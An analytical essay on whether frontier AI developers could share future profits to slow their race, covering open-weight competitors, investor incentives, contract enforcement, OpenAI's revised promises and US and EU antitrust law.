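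Patent pools hold together mainly because a patent owner that stays out risks seeing the pool collapse and losing sales along with everyone else. That incentive is weak in AI, because a developer that stays out of a profit-sharing agreement loses only its claim on the others' profits. The developers most confident of winning value that claim least.

The developers do complement one another in general safety research. An agreement could also give developers a reason to join by offering signatories something outsiders need, such as access to one another's internal models. Outsiders would then be at a disadvantage, as they were with the sewing machine patents. But a developer already ahead of the signatories would have little use for their models.

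### How far behind the outsiders are

Several of the most likely outsiders publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can download and run the models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding the day a publicly available closed model first matched each open model's score on an Artificial Analysis index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

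Epoch AI, a research group, similarly finds that the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind since January 2026. By Raschka's measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 was already 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025. Raschka cautions that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so the real lead could be longer.

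A three-month lead doesn't leave much room to slow down. If every leading American company stopped improving its models and Moonshot kept going at the leaders' former pace, Moonshot would catch up in three months. If the leaders continued at half speed, it would take six months, and at nine-tenths speed, two and a half years. In the earlier extension of Gan's model, pooling half the prize stretched the most dangerous period from 18 months to 29. An outsider that started three months behind and didn't slow down would catch up after about eight months.

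This assumes that outsiders would keep up their pace without the leaders' help. If outsiders learn a lot from the leaders' published research or from their models' answers, they would slow down when the leaders did, and the gap would close more gradually.

An outsider also gives the signatories a new reason to hurry. Suppose four of five equal developers have agreed to split the whole $100 billion prize equally if any of them wins. If one of them sprints and raises its chance of winning by ten percentage points, taking 2.5 points from each of the other four developers, only the points taken from the outsider add to the pool's expected winnings. Those points are worth $2.5 billion to the pool and $625 million to the sprinter, compared with the $10 billion the sprinter would gain if nobody had shared. That is a fairly weak incentive for any one signatory. But if all four sped up together and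 took ten points from the outsider, each would gain $2.5 billion, so they might agree to race as a group.

Open-weight developers might not add much money to the agreement if they joined. Other companies can run a published model and charge for it, and the developer earns nothing from those sales unless its licence requires payment. Cheap models that are nearly as good as the leader's also limit what the leader can charge. If that continues, there will be less profit to win, and companies will have less reason to race whether or not they share it.

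### Whether investors would leave the signatories

A developer that promises to give away part of its future profit may find it harder to raise money. "The Windfall Clause" treats this as a serious problem. Suppose two developers each have a 20% chance of winning the $100 billion prize. If one has promised half of any winnings to charity, its claim on the prize is worth $10 billion to investors, compared with $20 billion for its rival's. To raise $2 billion, it would have to sell about 20% of its claim, while the rival would have to sell only 10%. Investors would prefer the company that hadn't signed, which could then buy more chips and become more likely to win.

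The researchers suggested that companies could meet their obligation by giving away shares instead of cash. A company could then raise money by selling new shares with a stronger claim on its profits, so the donation wouldn't deter new investors.

A former equity analyst replied that the form of payment makes little difference. A company that owes $1 billion in cash can sell shares to raise it, and one that owes $1 billion in shares can spend that much buying back others. Giving new investors priority in a bankruptcy doesn't help either, because a bankrupt company would owe nothing under the clause. Exempting new shares would protect their buyers, but it would also let the company escape its promise. If a company with 80 shares promised half its profits and then sold 10 exempt shares, the promise would cover 44% of its profits, and after many such sales it would cover almost none.

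One of the researchers later favoured issuing a special class of shares when the company signs and keeping them in a trust. These shares would rank behind all the others and be worth little at first. New investors would at least know what the company had promised, but the promise would still cost them money if the company won.

Profit sharing creates less of a problem, because the money goes to other companies' shareholders. If four of five equal developers pool half of a $100 billion prize, each gives up an expected $10 billion and gets an expected $10 billion back from the pool, so its investors lose nothing on average. Investors in an unusually strong signatory would lose, however. If a signatory had a 40% chance of winning and the outsider had 20%, pooling half the prize would reduce that signatory's expected winnings from $40 billion to $30 billion.

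The greater danger is that investors will expect the signatories to slow down. In the example at the start of this section, one developer stayed out and its chance of winning rose to 30%, while each signatory's fell to 17.5%. Investors would have reason to put more money into the outsider, which could use it to pull further ahead. The lower risk of disaster wouldn't lead investors to prefer the signatories, because it protects the outsider's profits just as well.

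## Whether the winner could be made to pay

Suppose enough developers sign and one of them wins. In the earlier example of four developers that pool half of a $100 billion prize, the winner owes the other three a total of $37.5 billion. In the model of Bova and colleagues, fear of disaster keeps companies committed during the race, but that fear is gone once one of them has won. If the winner cares only about money, it will pay only if refusing would cost more.

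Refusing could cost the winner in three ways. A court could order it to pay damages, other companies could stop doing business with it, and it could forfeit assets that the other signatories already hold. Let *T* be the payment it owes, *K* the assets it would forfeit, *L* the profit it would lose on other business, and *q* the chance that the others win in court and collect the rest. If the forfeited assets count towards the debt, the winner pays when

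*T* < *K* + *q*(*T* − *K*) + *L*.

Suppose *q* is 60%, the lost business is worth $5 billion and the others hold none of the winner's assets. Refusing then costs the winner $27.5 billion and paying costs $37.5 billion, so it refuses. If the others held $25 billion of its assets, refusing would cost as much as paying.

The two sides might settle instead. With no assets in hand, the losers can expect only $22.5 billion from a lawsuit, so both sides would rather settle for any amount between $22.5 billion and $27.5 billion than litigate. Developers that foresaw such a settlement would slow down only as much as if they had pooled 30% to 37% of the prize and payment were certain.

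### The windfall clause as a contract

The windfall clause is the most detailed legal design for a promise of this kind, although the money would go to the public rather than to other developers. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) explains how it could bind a company under American law. The amount the company owes each year depends on its profit as a share of world economic output.

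| Profit as a share of world output | Share of the profit in this bracket that the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profit within its bracket. A company whose profit equals 2% of world output would therefore give away about 10% of that profit.

These thresholds are very high. Apple's profit in 2018 was about 0.06% of world output, so Apple would have owed nothing. If the world produces $120 trillion a year, a developer that earned $1 trillion would owe about $9 billion, which would hardly change its reasons to race. A profit-sharing agreement would need much lower thresholds.

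The high thresholds make the promise cheap to sign. In a shorter version of the proposal, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) considered a company with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060. If it did, it would owe $488 billion a year, but the expected cost in 2019 was about $649 million. American courts generally judge directors' decisions by what the directors knew at the time, so a promise can be lawful even if it later becomes enormously expensive. A company that grants stock options makes a similar promise, which can become expensive if the company succeeds. Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg options in 2005, when the company was still small, and they later brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax.

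A developer with a realistic chance of winning couldn't call profit sharing a cheap promise. But if the signatories are equally likely to win, its directors could point out that it expects to receive as much as it pays.

Someone also needs the right to sue. Under the windfall clause, that right would belong to the organizations that receive the money and spend it on good causes. Courts don't usually enforce a bare promise to make a gift, so O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that these organizations give something in return, such as publicity for the donor. American courts also enforce some promises because another person relied on them. They are especially willing to enforce promises to charities this way, though California and New York require proof that someone acted on the promise.

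Profit sharing avoids this difficulty, because each developer makes its promise in exchange for the others'.

The winner's own shareholders might ask a court to block the payment. O'Keefe and colleagues think they would probably fail in Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated. Blocking the payment would harm recipients who had done nothing wrong, and shareholders would normally have only three years after the contract was signed to object. O'Keefe and colleagues also recommend making small payments well before any windfall, because a company that has been paying for years would find it harder to argue that it never meant the promise to be binding.

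### When damages fall short

A developer could try to avoid sharing its profits by moving them to a subsidiary, paying them out to shareholders or selling its AI to a company that hasn't signed. O'Keefe and colleagues respond that the contract can cover the whole corporate group, that a company must allow for its debts before it pays dividends, and that the price of any sale would count as profit, so the seller would still owe a share of it. They don't claim that this closes every loophole.

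A developer could still avoid paying through a sale in which the buyer pays the developer's shareholders directly. Suppose a developer close to a breakthrough transfers its best laboratory to a new company in exchange for shares in it, then passes those shares on to its own shareholders. They still own the laboratory, but the developer itself may never earn the profits from the breakthrough.

The other signatories could sue, but a court would have to value profits not yet earned. English courts award damages for losses that both sides could have expected when they signed, but the courts disregard chances they consider "remote speculation". If the developer's managers privately put its chance of winning at 80%, the others have lost a claim worth $30 billion. A judge who put the chance at 5% would award $1.9 billion. The developer would gain by breaking the contract even if it were certain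 to lose the case, which economists call an efficient breach.

*England & Wales & Windfalls*, an online analysis of the clause under English law, treats this lack of remedies as the clause's most serious weakness. It also warns that a court often won't order the developer to keep its promise. English courts usually make such orders only when money would be inadequate compensation. They won't make one to enforce a bare promise of a gift, or when the order would force the developer to break a contract with a buyer who acted in good faith.

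The problem is much smaller if the winner has already earned the prize and refuses to pay, because the amount is then in its accounts. Profit sharing is therefore most vulnerable when insiders can see who is likely to win but outsiders can't.

The signatories could agree in advance that a panel of experts would value any lost claim. Courts rarely overturn such valuations. But every developer would want sceptics on the panel, and a developer that was secretly ahead would still know more than the experts. The contract could also state that winning was a realistic possibility, to stop a developer from later calling it remote speculation. An English court might reject this statement as a penalty, because it could lead to huge damages over profits that never arrived.

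Another repair is a duty to act in good faith, which would cover tricks the drafters hadn't thought of. English courts tend to read such duties narrowly, so *England & Wales & Windfalls* recommends explaining the contract's purpose at the start and combining a general duty with specific ones. For example, a developer might have to give a day's notice before transferring rights to its AI in exchange for shares, so that the others could ask a court to stop the transfer.

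Rivals have some advantages over a charity in such a case. They understand the technology, and if a judge doubted that AI could ever earn so much, they could show that investors were buying the developer's shares at a valuation of hundreds of billions of dollars when it broke the agreement.

None of this helps if the winner is too powerful for the courts. O'Keefe and colleagues consider a company that bribes or threatens judges, or has better legal arguments because it has better AI. They suggest choosing courts with wide reach, making the winner pay the other side's legal fees, and giving the other side access to any AI that would help the winner in court. Sharing the AI would require the winner's cooperation when it had the most reason to refuse.

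### Holding something before the race ends

The losers would be in a stronger position if they already held something valuable when the race ended. The table compares four ways to arrange this.

| Arrangement | What the losers need from a court | How the winner could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Promise of cash | An award of the full amount, and the power to collect it | Hide profits, move the business or delay |
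| Shares in one another | Protection for minority shareholders | Issue cheap new shares or move valuable work to another company |
| Deposit with a neutral party (escrow) | Enforcement of the rule for releasing the deposit | Dispute who won or refuse to add more |
| Joint company | Enforcement of the company's rights to the research | Hire away its staff or demand new terms |

Some companies already hold shares in developers they compete with. According to Fortune (2025), Microsoft's stake in OpenAI was 27%, worth about $135 billion. If OpenAI became $100 billion more valuable, Microsoft would gain $27 billion without anyone having to send it a payment. But the sharing goes only one way, because OpenAI holds no matching stake in Microsoft.

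Amazon has invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI, and the chipmaker Nvidia has invested in both OpenAI and xAI. Shishene Jing, who worked on a US government inquiry into these partnerships, also describes a $45 billion deal under which SpaceX supplies computing power to Anthropic. Jing worries that SpaceX might compete less hard against such a valuable customer. Supporters of profit sharing want competition to ease in a similar way in the race for more capable models. Because of the deal, SpaceX could also threaten to withhold computing power if Anthropic broke a promise. A winner would lose much more by refusing to pay if it depended on its rivals for chips or data centers.

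Issuing new shares lowers the value of existing ones only if the company sells the new shares for less than they are worth. Suppose three losers together own 37.5% of a winner worth $100 billion. If the winner doubles its number of shares and sells the new ones at full price, the losers own a smaller part of a more valuable company, and their stake is still worth $37.5 billion. If it sells the new shares to friendly investors for almost nothing, the losers' stake falls to about $18.8 billion.

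In England, existing shareholders normally have the right to buy new shares first, unless holders of 75% of the votes agree to waive it. Three losers who together held 37.5% of the votes could block the waiver. In Delaware, shareholders have this right only if the company's charter grants it. O'Keefe and colleagues preferred nonvoting shares for windfall recipients, but losers with nonvoting shares would have to rely on the contract to stop the company from issuing new shares cheaply.

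An escrow deposit is simpler to collect, but developers would have to put up the money before anyone had won. In the example at the start of this section, a deposit of $25 billion was enough to make the winner pay. If the prize were $1 trillion and nothing else changed, the winner would owe $375 billion and the deposit would have to be about $363 billion. No young company could spare that much cash, and any company that could would have much less left for research.

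Developers could deposit their own shares instead, since these become more valuable as the company succeeds. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest a bond that turns into shares only when a company earns windfall profits. OpenAI has a similar arrangement with the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls it. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes a warrant, or right to obtain shares on set terms, that gives the Foundation significant additional shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The Foundation's original 26% stake was worth about $130 billion, which valued the company at about $500 billion, so meeting that condition would take a value above roughly $5 trillion if the number of shares stayed the same. Rivals could use a similar formula, and a court would have to check only the share price, not the company's costs.

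A joint company would need clear legal title to its models and research, so that no owner could take them and leave. It would have more trouble keeping its researchers. California, where most of the leading American developers have their headquarters, generally doesn't let employers stop staff from joining a competitor. An owner that had contributed the strongest researchers could therefore demand a larger share by threatening to hire them back.

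### What happened to OpenAI's promises

OpenAI has made several promises about what would happen if it succeeded. They show how such promises can change as a developer grows, although none created a profit pool among rivals.

The first was a limit on investors' profits. When it set up a for-profit company in March 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced that its first investors could earn at most 100 times what they had put in, with anything more going to the nonprofit. OpenAI negotiated the limit separately with each investor and expected later investors to accept lower limits. It also warned that "we may update our implementation as the world changes".

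OpenAI loosened its profit cap before removing it. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* cites press reports that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, it would double about every four years. In a 2025 letter, chief executive Sam Altman wrote that the capped-profit system had "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort". Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* notes that investors in the two most recent funding rounds could reportedly demand back $26.6 billion, plus interest, if OpenAI didn't remove the nonprofit's controls by certain deadlines.

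In October 2025, OpenAI replaced the limited claims with ordinary shares, whose value has no cap. The nonprofit kept control and received its 26% stake and the warrant. Taylor (2025) wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that OpenAI had spent nearly a year in talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware and had made several changes as a result. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that the nonprofit had given up far more than it received, because it had previously held most of the rights to future profits.

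The exchange was a renegotiation, completed without any finding that OpenAI had broken its promise. Whether the nonprofit gained or lost depends on how well OpenAI does. If OpenAI is moderately successful, the nonprofit's shares give it part of the gains, even though investors might never have reached their limits under the old system. The change weakened the promise most in the case of extreme success, which the promise was designed for. The nonprofit would have received everything above those limits, but now most of the gains would go to other shareholders unless the warrant yields a great deal.

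Rivals owed money under a profit-sharing agreement would probably be harder to persuade to give up their claims cheaply than the nonprofit was. The nonprofit controlled the company whose investors wanted the change, and it needed that company to keep raising money. A losing developer would not have this reason to agree.

OpenAI's second promise did concern rivals. Its 2018 charter committed it to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project with similar values that came close to building AGI first. The charter left the details to "case-by-case agreements", but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. In 2019 OpenAI added that it would merge with such an organization even if its own investors received nothing. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later cited both the promise to assist and the profit limit as safeguards.

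In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) omits the promise and instead expects "periods where we need to collaborate" with governments and other AGI efforts. Desmarais (2026) reported the omission in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, although the 2018 charter reportedly remained on OpenAI's website. OpenAI has announced no case in which the promise applied, so there is no known breach. The promise seems to have lapsed, or at least to have become less important. Like the White House Accord, it specified no penalty and gave no particular company a contract it could enforce.

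OpenAI's contract with Microsoft included payments between companies that now compete. In July 2019, Microsoft became OpenAI's preferred partner for selling technology short of AGI, according to Fortune (2019). Microsoft's commercial rights would end once OpenAI achieved AGI. This was almost the reverse of profit sharing, since Microsoft would lose its claim just as the largest profits became possible.

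The companies then needed to decide what counted as AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces their attempts. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people. A 2023 agreement reportedly required systems able to generate the maximum profits due to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. That test still relied on a forecast of profits rather than actual profits, so it could have led to the same kind of dispute as damages for profits not yet earned.

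In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that independent experts would have to confirm any declaration of AGI. Microsoft also secured rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including those developed after AGI. Six months later, in April 2026, the companies replaced the expert requirement with an agreement that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, regardless of what OpenAI's technology could do. In return for other changes, Microsoft gave up its exclusive license and stopped sharing its own revenue with OpenAI.

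The new terms followed a disagreement over OpenAI's deal with Amazon, which planned to invest $50 billion. Microsoft had hinted that it might dispute the deal but took no legal action, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). Microsoft and OpenAI both had a lot to lose from a fight, because OpenAI still relied on Microsoft's data centers and Microsoft owned more than a quarter of OpenAI. They kept the payments going and changed the terms by agreement, as a winner and its rivals might do if they still needed one another.

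OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, according to a source cited by Quartz (2026). The April agreement kept the rate but capped the total. Reuters (2026) relayed a report it could not verify that the cap was $38 billion. At that limit, payments would stop after $190 billion in sales if the 20% applies to all of OpenAI's revenue. Microsoft would then receive no share of further revenue, but its shares in OpenAI would continue to rise with the company's value. Developers that want to share an extremely large prize would therefore do better to hold shares in one another than to rely on a capped share of revenue.

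## Whether antitrust law would allow it

A court will help the losers collect their money only if the agreement was lawful. Antitrust law limits the contracts that competitors may sign, and a promise among OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to split their profits would interest competition authorities in the US and Europe.

### Two tests for agreements between rivals

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law since 1890, prohibits every contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Nearly every contract restrains somebody's trade, so courts use two tests to decide which agreements are illegal. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) describes both. Under the per se rule, courts condemn agreements such as price-fixing without examining their effects. Under the rule of reason, they weigh an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to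 competition. If the harm looks obvious, they sometimes take a "quick look", which requires the companies to justify the agreement straight away.

The choice of test often decides the case. Under the per se rule, a plaintiff has to prove little more than that the companies agreed. Under the rule of reason, the plaintiff must also show that the agreement harmed competition. That takes years of work on economic evidence, and plaintiffs usually fail.

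Customers who win an antitrust suit can recover three times what the unlawful agreement cost them, and they can collect the whole sum from any one participant. If a profit-sharing agreement had added $2 billion to customers' bills, a single signatory could end up paying $6 billion. Price-fixing is also a crime, for which executives can go to prison.

Section 1 applies only to agreements, so a windfall clause that one developer adopts by itself carries little risk. A clause that takes effect only once every rival has signed, like the one Bova and colleagues modeled, looks much more like an agreement between competitors, even though the money goes to the public.

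### Newspapers, grocers and gasoline

The Supreme Court case closest to profit sharing is *Citizen Publishing v. United States* (1969). In 1940 the only two daily newspapers in Tucson, Arizona, set up a jointly owned company to print, sell and distribute both papers, while their newsrooms stayed separate. The joint company set subscription and advertising prices. The owners split all profits in a fixed ratio and promised not to start a competing business in the area. Their combined yearly profit before tax grew from about $28,000 in 1940 to $1.7 million in 1964.

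The Court condemned the arrangement. It objected to the profit pool because dividing profits in a fixed ratio gives each newspaper less reason to compete for readers and advertisers. AI developers would have trouble answering this objection, because supporters recommend profit sharing as a way to weaken the incentive to compete. A plaintiff's lawyer could introduce the supporters' own models of the AI race as evidence.

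The precedent isn't conclusive, though. The newspapers had also fixed prices and agreed not to compete with each other, so the Court never had to decide whether a profit pool alone would be illegal per se.

Congress responded with the Newspaper Preservation Act of 1970. It protected many existing arrangements like Tucson's and allowed new ones if the Attorney General found that one of the papers was in probable danger of financial failure. The papers could set prices together and pool their profits, but they had to keep separate newsrooms. Congress thus legalized profit pooling between rivals to preserve a second editorial voice in a city, a goal other than protecting competition.

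The law may also have made some papers compete harder before they applied. The two Detroit dailies kept their prices low and lost money for years, then asked permission to combine. An administrative law judge recommended against it. He found that the losses came from a fight for dominance in which both papers knew they could seek a joint arrangement if neither won. The Attorney General approved the arrangement anyway in 1988, and the courts let his decision stand. A law that allowed AI developers to pool profits only after their race had become dangerous could similarly encourage them to keep racing until it reached that point.

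A more recent case went better for the companies. In 2003 the supermarket chains Albertsons, Vons, Ralphs and Food 4 Less expected a strike in Southern California. They agreed that any chain whose share of their combined sales rose during the strike would pay the others 15% of the extra revenue, much as the airlines had done under the Mutual Aid Pact. The payments totaled nearly $150 million.

California sued and asked the court to condemn the sharing per se or after a quick look. A three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, sided with the state in 2010, but a larger panel reversed that decision in *California v. Safeway* (2011). The larger panel didn't find it obvious that the chains had stopped competing. They still faced other supermarkets, and a shopper they lost during the strike might never come back. A chain that earned 15 cents on each extra dollar of sales would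 have made nothing from new shoppers during the strike, but it would have kept all the profit from those who stayed afterward.

The judges refused to condemn the sharing without a full rule-of-reason analysis, and California lost because it had given up the option of arguing for one. They didn't declare the sharing lawful. The table compares the two cases with an AI profit pool.

| | Tucson newspapers | California grocers | AI developers |
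|---|---|---|---|
| What they shared | All profits | 15% of extra revenue | Part or all of the prize |
| For how long | Decades | The strike and a short time afterward | As long as the prize lasts |
| Competitors outside the agreement | No other daily paper | Other supermarkets | Chinese developers and any American company that didn't sign |
| Other promises | Joint prices and no competing businesses | None on prices | Probably a minimum of safety effort |

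An AI agreement would not set joint prices, which counts strongly in its favor. But the grocers could expect normal competition to resume within months, whereas the AI agreement would cover competition that might permanently decide who leads the market.

Developers could copy the grocers by pooling a small fraction of their profits for a short time. This would lower the legal risk, but it would probably also do little to slow the race, judging by the earlier figures for a 10% pool.

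Companies have more freedom if they actually combine their businesses. In 1998, Texaco and Shell merged their refining and gasoline sales in the western United States in a joint venture called Equilon. Equilon sold gasoline under both brands at a single price, and service station owners sued, alleging price-fixing. In *Texaco v. Dagher* (2006), the Supreme Court rejected the claim. The companies had pooled their capital, shared the risk of loss as well as the profits, and no longer competed in that market, so the venture was a seller setting its own prices.

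A joint AI company could rely on *Dagher* if its owners gave up their separate frontier work, but not if they kept competing laboratories and merely called the payments between them a joint venture. In *American Needle v. NFL* (2010), the Court held that football teams could violate Section 1 through their jointly owned licensing company, because each team was an independent business with its own interests.

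### Safety as a defense

Even if the companies could show that sharing profits made a catastrophe less likely, courts applying American antitrust law might not count that in their favor.

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that engineers who competed on price would do worse work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the Act reflects Congress's decision that competition produces better results, and that judges are unlikely to make an exception because an industry considers itself too dangerous for competition.

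Felstead thinks the argument that AI is different may have merit. The harm from an AI catastrophe would fall largely on people who had never bought the product, so even well-informed customers couldn't prevent it by choosing a safer supplier. The engineers' clients, by contrast, could have paid more for a better engineer. But a court that accepted this argument would have to weigh lives saved against competition lost, and the rule of reason provides no agreed way to do that.

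The developers might do better to argue that cooperation improves the product. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court said it would ordinarily condemn an agreement to limit output, but it applied the rule of reason to college football because teams have to agree on some things to have any games to sell. AI developers could say that customers want safe systems, can't judge safety for themselves and benefit when companies share test methods. This would be a good defense of shared testing but a weaker defense of a profit pool, since companies can test one another's models without splitting their earnings.

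A direct agreement to slow down is even riskier. Felstead notes that an agreement to stop developing and releasing products is formally a limit on output, so a court could hold it illegal per se. Felstead argues that even OpenAI's 2018 promise to assist a rival could become unlawful once the two companies settled the details. A profit-sharing agreement avoids this problem if it leaves every company free to go as fast as it likes. If the signatories also promise to maintain their safety effort or limit their research, the agreement restrains competition through those promises as well as through profit-sharing.

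### What joint research can cover

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives rivals some protection when they do research together. Congress passed the original law in 1984, and the research ventures that Duso and colleagues studied had registered under it. Congress extended it to joint production in 1993. Courts must judge qualifying ventures under the rule of reason. If the members notify the government of their venture, a losing defendant pays only the actual harm instead of three times as much. The defendant in the earlier example would then owe $2 billion rather than $6 billion.

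Felstead thinks that well-designed safety collaborations could qualify, because the Act covers experiments, prototype testing and the exchange of research findings. But the Act excludes agreements that restrict output. It also excludes exchanges of information about costs, sales and profitability that the venture doesn't reasonably need, and most restrictions on members' outside research. The signatories of a profit-sharing agreement would need to see one another's profits and would probably want to limit one another's private research. The Act wouldn't protect either practice unless it was a necessary part of the joint work.

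Courts similarly ask whether a legitimate project reasonably needs the restraint attached to it. If five developers spent $1 billion together on detecting when a model is deceiving its users, they could easily justify dividing the royalties from a method they invented. They would have much more trouble explaining why the project required them to share $50 billion in profits from chatbots and coding tools.

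The developers' best argument for sharing profits would be that companies withhold valuable findings from rivals, and that a share in the rivals' success removes the reason to do so. Branstetter and Sakakibara's evidence on delayed patents suggests the same. A court would then ask whether a less restrictive arrangement would work, such as paying each company for the findings it contributed.

The Act also suits large, planned projects better than urgent ones. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* notes that researchers who discover a dangerous flaw may need to call their counterparts at another company the same day, without a formal contract to register. The government can review a proposed collaboration in advance, but this review often takes months.

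### Mergers and shareholdings

Section 7 of the Clayton Act of 1914 prohibits buying another company's shares or assets if the purchase may substantially lessen competition. It covers the joint company and cross-shareholdings, and a purchase can be illegal even if it doesn't give the buyer control. In 1957 the Supreme Court ruled against the chemical maker du Pont, which sold paint and fabrics to General Motors and owned 23% of its shares, bought about forty years earlier.

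The law exempts shares bought solely for investment, as long as the owner doesn't use them to reduce competition. Developers would find it hard to claim this exemption if they had announced that they were buying one another's shares in order to race less.

American authorities judge mergers partly with an index that adds up the squares of the companies' market shares. Five developers with 20% each would give an index of 2,000. If two of them merged, it would rise to 2,800. Under their 2023 merger guidelines, the authorities presume that a merger is harmful if it raises the index by more than 100 points to a level above 1,800.

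Economists have a modified version of the index for companies that own parts of one another. For every pair of companies, counted in both directions, it adds the product of their market shares times λ, the weight each company puts on the other's profit. If the five developers pooled half of their profits, λ would be one sixth and the index would rise by 1,333 points, more than if two of them merged. Pooling just 10% would add about 174 points. The authorities don't automatically apply their threshold to this version, but the figures suggest that they would see an agreement strong enough to slow the race as similar to a large merger.

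Cross-shareholdings still have some legal advantages. The authorities judge them case by case, and the developers could lower the risk by giving up votes, board seats and access to confidential plans. Andrew Ferguson, the current head of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has also been cautious about condemning AI investments. In early 2025 the FTC published a report on three partnerships between AI developers and large technology companies. Ferguson and another commissioner voted for the report but told readers to skip the section on possible harm to competition or read it "with tremendous skepticism", according to White & Case's *Eyes on AI*. But those partnerships mostly joined a cloud provider to a developer, and cross-shareholdings among all the leading developers would be harder to defend.

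### European law

An agreement signed in California can also break European Union law if it affects competition in Europe. Article 101 of the EU treaty prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and the Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide sales. The diesel cartel case showed that the Commission will punish companies for agreeing to limit technical progress, even if they don't fix prices.

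Companies can defend an agreement under Article 101(3) if it improves production or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, contains only the restrictions it needs, and leaves substantial competition in place. A lower risk of disaster might count as a benefit to consumers, so developers would have somewhat more room to argue about safety than under *Professional Engineers*. An agreement that every leading developer had joined would have trouble meeting the condition on competition.

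A separate EU regulation automatically exempts many joint research agreements. Competitors qualify only if their combined market share is 25% or less. If five developers split the market equally, any two would have 40%, which is over the limit. The regulation also does not exempt agreements that fix prices, limit sales or stop a participant from doing its own research in the same field after the joint project ends. Most combinations of leading developers would therefore have to defend their agreement under the four conditions.

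### The dispute in 2026

American developers spent much of 2026 asking for clearer permission to cooperate. The Justice Department and the FTC had withdrawn their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, opposed the withdrawal. By June 2026, according to Felstead, the agencies had opened a public inquiry into replacing the guidelines, and several groups had asked for guidance on AI safety.

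Supporters of changing antitrust law argue that fear of it prevents useful cooperation, including some that a court would allow. Lawsuits can last years and end in triple damages, so the safest advice a company's lawyers can give is usually to stay away from competitors. Chris Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. He testified that its members had talked cautiously about how to identify Chinese companies that train models on answers from the members' systems, but that antitrust concerns had kept them from ever discussing how to stop those companies.

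Just Security relayed that testimony in support of a bill that the article's writers had helped to shape. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced it on July 23, with a matching bill in the House. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would let companies exchange information and assistance on a list of serious AI risks, including theft by a foreign adversary, help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control and AI that dangerously improves itself. Companies could also agree to delay developing or releasing a system if they first told the Justice Department in writing which risk they were addressing and how far the delay would go.

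A company that relied on the bill would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing one of the listed risks. The Justice Department could ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase those risks overall. Companies sharing information could not fix prices, divide markets or exchange price and cost figures. Google and several AI safety groups welcomed the bill, according to *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks' office.

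The bill would do little for profit sharing. It doesn't mention payments between companies, and it allows only an insubstantial part of an agreement to serve any other purpose. A transfer of $37.5 billion would be hard to call insubstantial. Under the bill, rivals could therefore agree to slow down but not to compensate whichever of them lost the most by it. The bill does define "assistance" to include hardware, so it might protect a developer that gave its rivals computing power for safety research, as in the buy-back suggested earlier.

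Senators also tried to use the annual defense policy bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 17 that they had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the bill earlier in the year. By then the debate had intensified greatly, because Amodei's September essay had called for permission to coordinate a slowdown.

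Ferguson responded three days after the essay. Speaking for himself, he said that when companies ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption, "all of my alarm bells go off" (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was concerned that new regulations would keep small competitors out while the exemption let the large ones stop competing. Law360 headlined its story *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In business, a moat is whatever protects a company from new rivals.

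The administration had been pleased with the state of the market. In March, White House official Ryan Baasch said "we're blessed to have at least five frontier AI labs" and counted it a blessing that they kept overtaking one another, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). In August, Ferguson called competition among model developers "pretty ferocious", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). Supporters of profit sharing see this leapfrogging as the danger, so they and the administration disagree about whether the market is working as well as about the law.

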